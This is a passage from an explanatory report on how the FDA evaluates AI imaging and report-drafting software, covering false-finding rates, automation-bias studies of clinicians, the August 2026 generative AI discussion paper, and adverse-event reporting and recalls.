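Four months later the FDA (2023) cleared Qure.ai's qXR-LN as equivalent to the same Samsung detector. It found 84% of nodules, close to VisiRad's sensitivity, but put only 0.18 false marks on each film, about an eighth as many. In its reader study, doctors found 12 percentage points more of the nodules with the software, and their own false marks hardly changed. The two companies used different films and scored sensitivity differently, so the comparison is rough, but it is still good evidence that two products can be "substantially equivalent"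 to one predicate and leave the radiologist with very different numbers of false marks to check. qXR-LN had a specificity of 81% for whole films, so it raised a false alarm on nearly one normal film in five. The company describes its output as "adjunctive information only", so here too the radiologist has to judge the original image.

Software for CT scans has similar figures. Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* lists a sensitivity of 78.3% and 0.76 false positives per scan for a Fujifilm product that the FDA cleared in May 2026. The test used 300 scans, 200 of them normal.

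### Slides and skin

Paige Prostate and DermaSensor both took the De Novo route because neither had a suitable predicate. Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorized in 2021, marks the area of a prostate biopsy slide most likely to contain cancer, but the pathologist still makes the diagnosis. In the study behind the authorization, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images with and without the software. The FDA reported that it improved their detection of cancer by 7.3% on average and had no effect on their reading of benign slides.

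DermaSensor, authorized in January 2024, shines light into a skin lesion and measures how the tissue scatters it. It is meant for doctors who are not dermatologists, for use only on lesions they already find suspicious. In its main trial, it flagged about 96% of skin cancers, but also roughly four in five harmless lesions (a specificity of about 21%). That many false alarms may be tolerable when a family doctor is deciding whom to refer, since a dermatologist will look again. Because the device doesn't use photographs, its trial results don't show how well a chatbot can judge a photograph of a mole.

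### Why these tests don't suit a drafted report

All of these products answer questions fixed in advance, and a developer can test each answer. A draft-report generator may mention any of hundreds of findings. In the earlier calculation, checking for 100 independent findings at 99% specificity each put at least one false finding on 63% of normal films, though 99% would look excellent for any single finding. If the errors cluster, for instance because one blurred film causes several, fewer films will have false findings, but those films will have more of them.

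For 95% of normal films to have no false findings, each of the 100 findings would need a specificity of about 99.95%, or roughly one false alarm per 1,950 normal films. To show this for a single finding with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about 5,800 normal films without a false alarm, compared with the 200 normal scans in the Fujifilm test. If the system covered 1,000 findings at the same specificity, 40% of normal films would again have at least one false finding.

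A developer can reuse one set of normal films for every finding, but abnormal films are harder to get. If a condition appears on one film in 10,000, the developer has to search about a million films to collect 100 examples.

Developers say they can't test every finding. Palmer (2026) interviewed several of them in June for *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, an article for the health news site STAT. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told her that the industry was moving from products that mainly need high sensitivity to ones "where you have to be highly specific, as well". Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of the start-up Cognita, called testing each finding infeasible: "We can't do every one." The locations, severity grades and comparisons with earlier images in a draft report would also need testing.

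Developers also have a commercial reason to care about specificity. Palmer notes that many hospitals never adopted older detection tools because the extra alerts took up radiologists' time. Elad Walach, chief executive of Aidoc, told her that a draft has to be very accurate to help at all, since a radiologist who doesn't trust it gains nothing from it. This gives developers more reason to reduce the false findings radiologists notice than the plausible ones they accept and sign.

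Free text also creates a legal problem, because made-up content can take a product outside its intended use. The FDA gives the example of software that summarizes a conversation between doctor and patient. If the software adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it goes beyond the use its maker offered and the agency reviewed. Similarly, a draft-report generator authorized to describe four findings might describe a fifth.

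FDA scientists have been looking for other ways to test such systems. *Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices* (Garcia and Badano, 2024) compares three approaches, using chest X-ray reports as an example. Standard test sets are cheap and allow direct comparisons between products, but they cover few tasks, and developers can tune a model to the test. Expert review can handle new tasks, but it is expensive and experts often disagree. A second AI model can check many reports, but someone has to validate the checker, and the two models may share information or tendencies.

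At that time, the scientists were researching the third approach. They wanted to know whether software could check the findings in a generated report against those in a reference report. This would catch many invented findings, but like the published studies, it would depend on a complete reference report.

### What the FDA has authorized so far

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI. No company appears to have announced FDA authorization of a generative AI device since then. In late November, Harrison.ai still described its drafting software as investigational.

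Several companies do hold breakthrough designations. Cognita, which the large practice Radiology Partners bought in late 2025, received one in March 2026 for software that drafts chest X-ray reports. Aidoc followed in June and Harrison.ai in November. Modella AI has one for a tool that analyses pathology images together with clinical data. The designation helps developers. Blankemeier told Palmer that contact with the agency had cut each development cycle from months to weeks. Hospitals learn very little from the designation, because the FDA doesn't usually explain why a product qualified. Harrison.ai itself reports, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, that only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorization.

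The same announcement includes two results from the company's own tests. Radiologists finished reports in 49% less time with a draft, and the drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 types of important finding. Neither figure measures how often a draft describes findings that are not there, and a system that mentioned every disease on every film would have scored 100% on the second.

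Reuter reported that Aidoc's product, First Read, would cover more than 100 findings, but according to Palmer, the designation applies only when First Read detects and describes four life-threatening ones. A review limited to those four would resemble the review of an ordinary detection product and would not establish what evidence, if any, supports the rest of the draft.

The FDA has not authorized any software that drafts reports from images, so companies may not sell it. Radiology practices already use it, however, in research studies approved by an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects. Palmer found such studies at Radiology Partners and among Aidoc's customers. In June, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut planned to start a trial of First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units within a month. A patient injured after a fabricated finding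 could therefore have been a research subject, and her lawyer would want to see the study protocol and any consent form.

Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, has tried more than ten of these models. She told Palmer that they vary a lot, but generally measure and locate findings poorly and can still hallucinate. She expects AI to be used to draft reports anyway, and worries that radiologists will dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre ones.

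The FDA does not review most general chatbots before they are sold. Its authority depends on a product's intended use, and chatbot makers sell their products for general use. The FDA says that foundation models are not generally intended as medical devices, but that software which analyses a particular patient's data and gives that patient a diagnosis is a device it means to regulate. A chatbot that looks at someone's mole and names a melanoma appears to do exactly that, but it avoids review because its maker doesn't offer it for that purpose. If the maker advertised it as a mole checker, that would be evidence of an intended medical use, and the chatbot would probably become subject to review.

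Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. Nobody has to submit evidence for them, although they are the systems doctors are least likely to supervise. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she considers chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illness, wants the FDA to oversee them more closely even if their makers don't market them for health.

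### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should regulate generative AI in medicine. The FDA stresses that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. The paper also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. The comment period ended on 19 October.

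*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, which ranges from only offering information, to directing an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A draft report that mentions a nodule might count as information, and one that adds "CT recommended" would presumably direct an action, although both could start the same chain of tests.

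Developers can't yet tell from the grid what they have to do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA's paper doesn't match positions on the grid to the three existing device classes or to particular amounts of evidence. The FDA's paper also doesn't settle which generative products are medical devices, the most important question for chatbots.

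The FDA is considering an approach to testing before sale that is modelled on how doctors qualify. The agency calls it "competency-based", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A product would first go through standard tests of knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour, similar to a written exam. It would then go through what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. According to Lenz, this could mean running the software on past patients' images, having clinicians judge its answers, or running it alongside real care without anyone acting on the output. It could also mean a prospective study, which follows patients from the start.

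An exam is a reasonable way to test a system with too many possible outputs to check individually, but exam scores can mislead. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model beat radiologists on a chest X-ray test without seeing an X-ray. Running a system during real care, with its output hidden from clinicians, would reveal more about fabricated findings, because most of the films would be normal, as they are in practice, and each would have a radiologist's independent report.

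The FDA also asks what a product's performance should be measured against. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports two candidates: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and a median clinician in practice. The choice could make a large difference for fabricated findings. A system like AIRead, which did well against the hospital's own radiologists despite its many false opacities, might pass a comparison with ordinary practice on overall quality but fail a panel's check of each statement. Lenz's more basic objection is that the paper doesn't discuss how to define an acceptable output for software whose answers vary, which a developer has to do before anyone can test the product.

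In the paper's most consequential passage, quoted by Axios, the agency asks "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once a product is in use. Monitoring could include repeated testing, checks for declining performance, and clinicians' review of a sample of outputs. Some uncertainty before sale is unavoidable, since a model may change after its review, and rare errors will appear only in large numbers of patients. But accepting more of it would shift more of the risk to patients treated before problems are found. The trade would also depend on somebody comparing drafts with images, because a fabricated finding that a radiologist has signed looks like any other finding in the record. Lenz doubts that the agency will make this trade, since the FDA has been reluctant in practice to make a similar one that earlier guidance allowed.

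Many developers will build on another company's foundation model without knowing much about how that company trained it. The FDA suggests that model companies could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which device makers could then cite in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

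Early reactions were mostly favorable. Sharif Vakili, whose company UpDoc makes AI that follows up with patients between visits, praised the paper to MedTech Dive and said that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face a patchwork of rules. Walach of Aidoc called specific guidance helpful but not critical. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman said that many companies were reluctant to go first, so they were keeping to administrative tools until the requirements were clear.

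On the clinical side, Owens welcomed the attention to monitoring, which she thinks is still too loose. She said that academic hospitals such as her own examine AI tools closely, but that nobody has settled who must make sure a tool keeps working. She thinks vendors should do this, and that they don't always. If the FDA does accept less evidence before sale, it will matter more who is responsible for monitoring, both for patients and for courts deciding who should have noticed a problem.

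Formal rules may be years away. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual products. If it does so again, its first authorization of a draft-report generator will give competitors their best indication of how many false findings the agency will accept.

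## Do doctors catch false findings?

Doctors reject many of the false findings that AI shows them, but they also accept some that they would not have reported on their own. The averages from the reader studies behind FDA clearance don't show such cases, so other researchers have given doctors wrong answers on purpose or picked scans on which a real product had failed. Nearly all of these experiments showed doctors marks, labels or scores, and very few used a drafted report like the one in the biopsy case.

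Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence at hand contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) distinguishes two errors that can result. In an omission error, a doctor overlooks a real abnormality because the software didn't flag it. In a commission error, the doctor adopts a wrong suggestion, which is how fabricated findings, such as a nodule that isn't there, cause harm.

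The bias may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it had the AI label. A radiologist who checks a trainee's draft may therefore face a similar risk.

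### Wrong answers on X-rays and scans

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested almost the same decision as in the biopsy case. Six radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer, and CT scans had shown that the other half had no nodule or mass. The radiologists read the same films four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with what they believed were three different AI programs. One of the researchers had chosen every AI answer himself. He labelled 8 normal films "abnormal" and 4 cancers "normal", and gave the right answer for the other 78.

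In two of the AI sessions, the radiologists believed that the patient's file would include the AI's answer, and in the other, that the researchers would delete it. In the last session, the supposed AI also drew a box around each suspicious area. One radiologist realized that the cover story was false, so the results include only the other five. The table gives the error rates on the 12 films with wrong answers.

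| Session | CT advised for a healthy patient (8 films) | No CT advised for a patient with cancer (4 films) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI answer kept on file | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI answer deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI answer kept, with a box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The false "abnormal" labels made the radiologists recommend many more unnecessary CTs. But even without AI, they recommended a CT for about half of these healthy patients, probably in part because the researchers had told them that every patient was a smoker aged 55 to 75. With so few readers and films, the true rate without AI could be anywhere from 19% to 82%, so it is more certain that false labels increased CT recommendations than by how much.

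Radiologists followed the false alarms slightly less often when they thought nobody would keep the AI's answer. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to only about 2 of 40 readings. Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists feel legally safer agreeing with an AI when its answer is on file. Researchers have also examined this fear with mock juries. The five radiologists could not be sued over these films, so the effect might be larger at work. The box reduced missed cancers, but its apparent effect on false alarms could be due to chance. The radiologists also saw the box last, after they had already read the films three times.

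Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. According to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides follow-up. They saw suggested categories, supposedly from an AI, that were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

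This comparison uses different mammograms, so harder cases may explain part of the drop. A wrong BI-RADS category can be too low or too high. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice influences even experienced radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often they accept a lesion that isn't there.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial product's real errors in detecting aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. Nine readers in Munich, in three groups of three, examined 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries, once with the software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had mistaken normal vessels, such as a loop or a small branch, for an aneurysm. Each group gave 30 ratings of these false alarms.

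| Readers | "Certainly no aneurysm", without AI | "Certainly no aneurysm", with AI | Further MRI advised, without AI | Further MRI advised, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Among the inexperienced readers, who had at most a year in neuroradiology, the share of confident all-clears fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The very experienced readers, all certified neuroradiologists, gave the same number as before. The small changes in the middle group could be due to chance. The false alarms led to more MRI scans but not to more requests for catheter angiography, an invasive test.

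The software also helped the beginners, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital that removed it to prevent false alarms would lose that benefit. Kim and colleagues had encouraged trust in the software by first showing the readers five correct examples and telling them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they didn't believe, because of possible legal consequences. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

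British breast-screening readers had fewer false alarms with AI than without it, even on mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, but they missed more cancers when the software had missed them too. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the results that the team published in July 2026. On 14 mammograms with false marks from a commercial product, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 others, where the product had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

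The scores beside the marks may help explain this. The product marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so readers could see from the low scores that many marks were doubtful. On one normal mammogram, it made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged this mammogram without AI, and only two did so with it. Sentences in an AI-drafted report usually have no scores. Practice is another possible explanation, since the readers read the mammograms with AI six weeks after reading them without it.

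The readers still got most of these 14 cases wrong with AI. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib also described the readers' review of the false marks as quicker and more superficial. Hall adds that the study used only one company's software and that the readers had little experience with AI.

### Experiments and everyday practice

A large Swedish trial offers better evidence that doctors can filter out false alarms, because it involved real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two doctors. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false marks from the AI didn't cause more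 false alarms overall. The trial compared two whole systems for one narrow task, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's false marks the readers accepted.

The German chest X-ray study by Kromrey and colleagues also suggests that radiologists reject many false alarms. The AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who knew its results, and three times as many nodules. The radiologists rejected 173 of its roughly 250 nodule alarms, or about 70%. But the radiologists were two chest specialists who re-read only the films where the AI and the original report disagreed. Colleagues had written those reports without AI, so the specialists could presumably tell that another doctor had seen no nodule, a second opinion that a radiologist who starts from an AI draft doesn't have.

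The share of alarms that are false can be much higher in practice than in an experiment, even though one objection to the experiments is that they contain too many errors. Bernstein and colleagues gave wrong AI answers for 13% of films and Dratsch's team for 30% of the 40 test mammograms, while half of the scans in the Munich study had a false alarm. In Bernstein's experiment, only 8 of the 49 "abnormal" labels were wrong (16%), because half of the patients had cancer. In the earlier example of the collapsed-lung detector, 73% of alarms were wrong because the condition was rare. Radiologists who see mostly false alarms will probably learn to distrust them, so they may accept fewer at work than they did in Bernstein's experiment.

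The artificial setting could affect the results in either direction. No patient would have an unnecessary scan because of an answer, so participants had less reason to avoid reporting a doubtful finding. But Bernstein's radiologists often read the films on days set aside for research or administration, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift.

### Heatmaps, explanations and reading order

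Developers often add a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. In theory, a doctor who sees that the AI relied on a nipple shadow when it reported a nodule will reject the finding. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested this with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made the errors plausible. The radiologists saw some of the AI's answers before deciding for themselves and others afterwards.

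When the radiologists saw ordinary AI advice before deciding, they followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they saw it after deciding, they switched to the wrong answer in 33.9%. Heatmaps cut these rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. According to the article's headline, AI can make an error more persuasive, but Pesapane was referring to confident algorithms, not heatmaps.

That result probably makes heatmaps look better than they are. The radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice before the heatmap session. The researchers also created the errors by altering the recommendation. If the heatmaps still came from the original analysis, they may have clashed with the altered category in a way that the heatmap for a real error would not. The two most experienced readers still made a biased decision in about one altered case in six. In the opinion piece *What should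 we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

Other experiments have found little or no protection. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes a simulation in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, assessed chest X-rays with AI advice. The AI either highlighted the important part of the image or showed similar past cases. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with highlighting and 26.1% with past cases, according to RSNA. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with highlighting and 85.3% with past cases. Doctors also decided faster with highlighting, which leaves less time to question the advice.

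*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which the AI's answer alone raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%, and when the explanations changed a surgeon's mind, the change was a mistake 31% of the time. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a Korean team found that good written rationales helped readers accept correct advice but could also lead them to rely on wrong suggestions. The team thought expertise might protect against this.

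Pesapane advises radiologists to read the image before opening the AI's answer, which he considers the easiest protection available. His own experiment supports this only weakly, because radiologists who had already reached a decision gave in to the AI almost as often as those who saw its answer first. This unaided reading is normally skipped when an AI drafts the report. It may still be useful if the radiologist writes it down, since a later reviewer could then see what the AI changed.

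Dratsch suggests other safeguards, including showing the AI's confidence, teaching doctors how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing confidence would require a reliable figure, which the models in Wang and Li's study couldn't provide. Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even physicians who had been taught about AI.

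### Slides and skin

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight French pathologists examine 115 slides of biopsies from the larynx, with and without AI. The AI wrongly called three slides invasive carcinoma, and the pathologists corrected all three, even though the AI had reported high confidence in two. All three did show high-grade dysplasia, a serious precancerous change, so the pathologists were correcting an exaggerated diagnosis, which is a different task from rejecting a cancer reported in healthy tissue.

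Pathologists were less reliable when the AI missed a cancer. In 19 of 312 readings of carcinoma slides, both the AI and the pathologist got the diagnosis wrong. In five of those 19, the pathologist had recognized the cancer when reading without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of the AI consultations, experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The 7% can't be compared with Bernstein's percentages, which cover only films where the AI's answer was wrong.

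False cancer diagnoses are hard to count in ordinary practice because testing often stops once a pathologist finds cancer. In *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, a trial of AI for finding breast cancer in lymph nodes, nobody ordered a confirmatory stain when a pathologist saw tumour cells on the ordinary slide, so the trial couldn't detect false positives by the pathologist. The researchers believe such errors are extremely rare, and cite an earlier study with the same software in which one of three pathologists made one such error across 102 cases.

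In dermatology, doctors again did better than lay people. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and sometimes explained its answer in fluent text. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department, summarizes the version published in August 2026. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by about 21% if they saw its explanation and, according to Digital Health Insights, by 14.6% if they saw only its answer. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the wrong answer came with a convincing explanation.

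The physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion, particularly if it came with a written explanation. A family doctor is in roughly that position when a patient arrives with a chatbot's diagnosis of melanoma. *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts.

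### Draft reports

A radiologist can keep a false mark on an image out of the report by ignoring it, but a false sentence in a draft stays in the report unless the radiologist notices and deletes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. The task wasn't medical, but deleting a sentence and rewriting the report's conclusion also takes effort.

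Radiologists can find false sentences when that is their only job. In *RadMatch*, radiologists searched reports for planted errors without knowing how many there were. They recorded an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 4.2 in reports with five to seven, and almost none in reports without any. They may have missed more errors when there were more to find. A radiologist at work also has to read the scan and finish the report, usually with more patients waiting.

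*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that situation. One qualified radiologist and two trainees wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard template for a normal scan or from a simulated AI draft. The researchers used GPT-4 to make the drafts from the original radiologists' reports and planted one to three errors, including false findings and omissions, in half of them. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. The signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with a draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could be due to chance.

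The 30 reports written from drafts thus contained about eight significant errors. Roughly 15 of the drafts had at least one planted error, so the readers must have corrected many of these errors, unless many were trivial. But Acosta and colleagues didn't report how many false findings remained in the final reports. Their software also highlighted every abnormal statement, true or false, which would have drawn attention to an invented nodule. With only three readers, the study was too small to rule out a modest increase in errors. Four of its seven authors work for a2z Radiology AI.

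Doctors may also check less as they get used to a system. In a study by Eun Kyoung Hong and her co-authors, five radiologists used a research system to report on 756 chest X-rays. The share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2% over the experiment, while reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds per film, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. They weren't approving everything, though, and accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal films and 52.6% for abnormal ones.

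The increase could mean that the radiologists became careless, or that they stopped making unnecessary changes to the wording. Hong and her colleagues said the increase did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. An acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many drafts deserved to be accepted. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which reviewers found 70.5% of AI-generated chest X-ray reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of those written by radiologists.

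AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes an institution where radiologists used AI drafts for plain X-rays in live practice from November 2023 to April 2024, and colleagues reviewed some of the resulting reports. Such a review can catch a false finding that the radiologist accepted only if the reviewer checks the X-ray and isn't swayed by the report.

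No study published in 2026 appears to have measured how often doctors sign draft reports containing deliberately planted false findings. The closest is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation in which trainee radiologists read breast cases alongside a chatbot's written estimate of the cancer risk. They chose the correct next step in 126 of 150 assessments (84.0%) when the estimate was right, and in 101 of 150 (67.3%) when it was deliberately wrong, for instance when it gave a harmless lesion an intermediate risk. Most of the decline in diagnostic accuracy was among early-stage trainees, while advanced trainees' accuracy remained stable.

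A realistic test of drafts would need many more cases. Suppose that 2% of a product's drafts contain a significant false finding and that radiologists sign a quarter of those. A trial with 1,000 drafts would then produce 20 false findings, five of them signed, which is too few to compare two ways of displaying the draft or two levels of experience. Planting errors in a third of the drafts would provide enough, but radiologists who keep finding errors would soon check more carefully than they do at work.

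## What incidents have been reported?

No public record appears to establish that a finding fabricated by AI on a scan, a slide or a skin photograph has injured a patient. The FDA has received well over a thousand reports about devices that use AI, but very few concern software that interprets images. The reporting system is poorly suited to detecting this kind of error, so the small number is weak evidence that such injuries are rare.

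### How an error reaches the FDA

Under 21 CFR Part 803, the federal rule on device reporting, a company or hospital must file an adverse-event report if it suspects that a device caused harm, even without proof. The rule refers to deaths and serious injuries that a device "has or may have caused or contributed to" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The table summarizes the duties described in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

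| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | No duty | 10 work days |

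Manufacturers have only five work days to report if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals report a serious injury directly to the FDA only if they don't know who made the device, though they also send the agency a yearly summary. Physicians' offices don't have these duties. Individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch program.

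If the drafting software in the biopsy case were an authorized product, the family doctor would have no duty to report the collapsed lung. The hospital would have to report it to the developer if it considered the injury serious and suspected the software. The developer would then have 30 days to inform the FDA, so the agency would get most of its information from the developer.

If the radiologist had noticed the invented nodule and deleted it, the hospital would not have had to report anything. A complaint to the developer, even a spoken one, would require the developer to determine whether the error was reportable. But a radiologist who corrects drafts all day is unlikely to complain about each error.

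The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Each entry has a code for malfunction, injury or death and a written account of what happened, but much of the rest is often blank. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate the rate of reports per use.

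### What the reports are about

Most of the 943 reports did not involve reading images. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples accounted for 319 and a blood-sugar monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. (The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but the four most-reported product types in its table account for only 82%.) Two reports, or 0.2%, concerned software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans. No report carried the FDA's product codes for software that marks fractures or lesions suspicious for cancer.

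The codes for injury and death are unreliable too. Both reports coded as deaths involved users of the blood-sugar monitor, and neither written account gave a reason to blame the device. Another 101 reports concerned HeartFlow, which calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. In one, a patient with a normal result later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the wrong result to one of its analysts, not the software.

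A more recent count found even fewer reports about image-reading software. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a 2026 analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists 244 authorized AI products whose product codes have never had an adverse-event report or a recall. They include 83 products that flag urgent scans, 32 that assess lesions for cancer, 9 that look for fractures and 2 for pathology slides. Babic and colleagues, however, found two reports on urgent-scan software, perhaps because the two teams matched reports to products differently. Hardian Health did find three reports on dental detection software and one on breast MRI software. Even if it missed a few more, the total is implausibly low given the false-alarm rates that the products' makers disclose.

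Recalls are a second source of evidence. In a recall, the manufacturer corrects or removes a product that breaks FDA rules, and for software the correction may be just an update. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices authorized up to August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). They had recalled 30 of the 692 radiology devices (4.3%), but this group includes scanners as well as software that interprets scans. Across all specialties, manufacturers recalled 2.1% of software-only products and 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware.

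Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for problems with the same 903 devices. They found none for 826 of them, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826. These 22 were about half of all the recalled devices, which is good evidence that a product with no reported problems can still have faults.

An earlier study, published in August 2025, counted recalls differently and found 182, affecting 60 of 950 devices. According to TechTarget, 109 of the 182 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Not all of these were necessarily fabricated findings, since a measurement error could just as well be a wrong reading from a monitor. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, the lead author, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

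### The cases Reuters found

In February 2026 the news agency Reuters published *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation of AI devices that drew on these files. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own.

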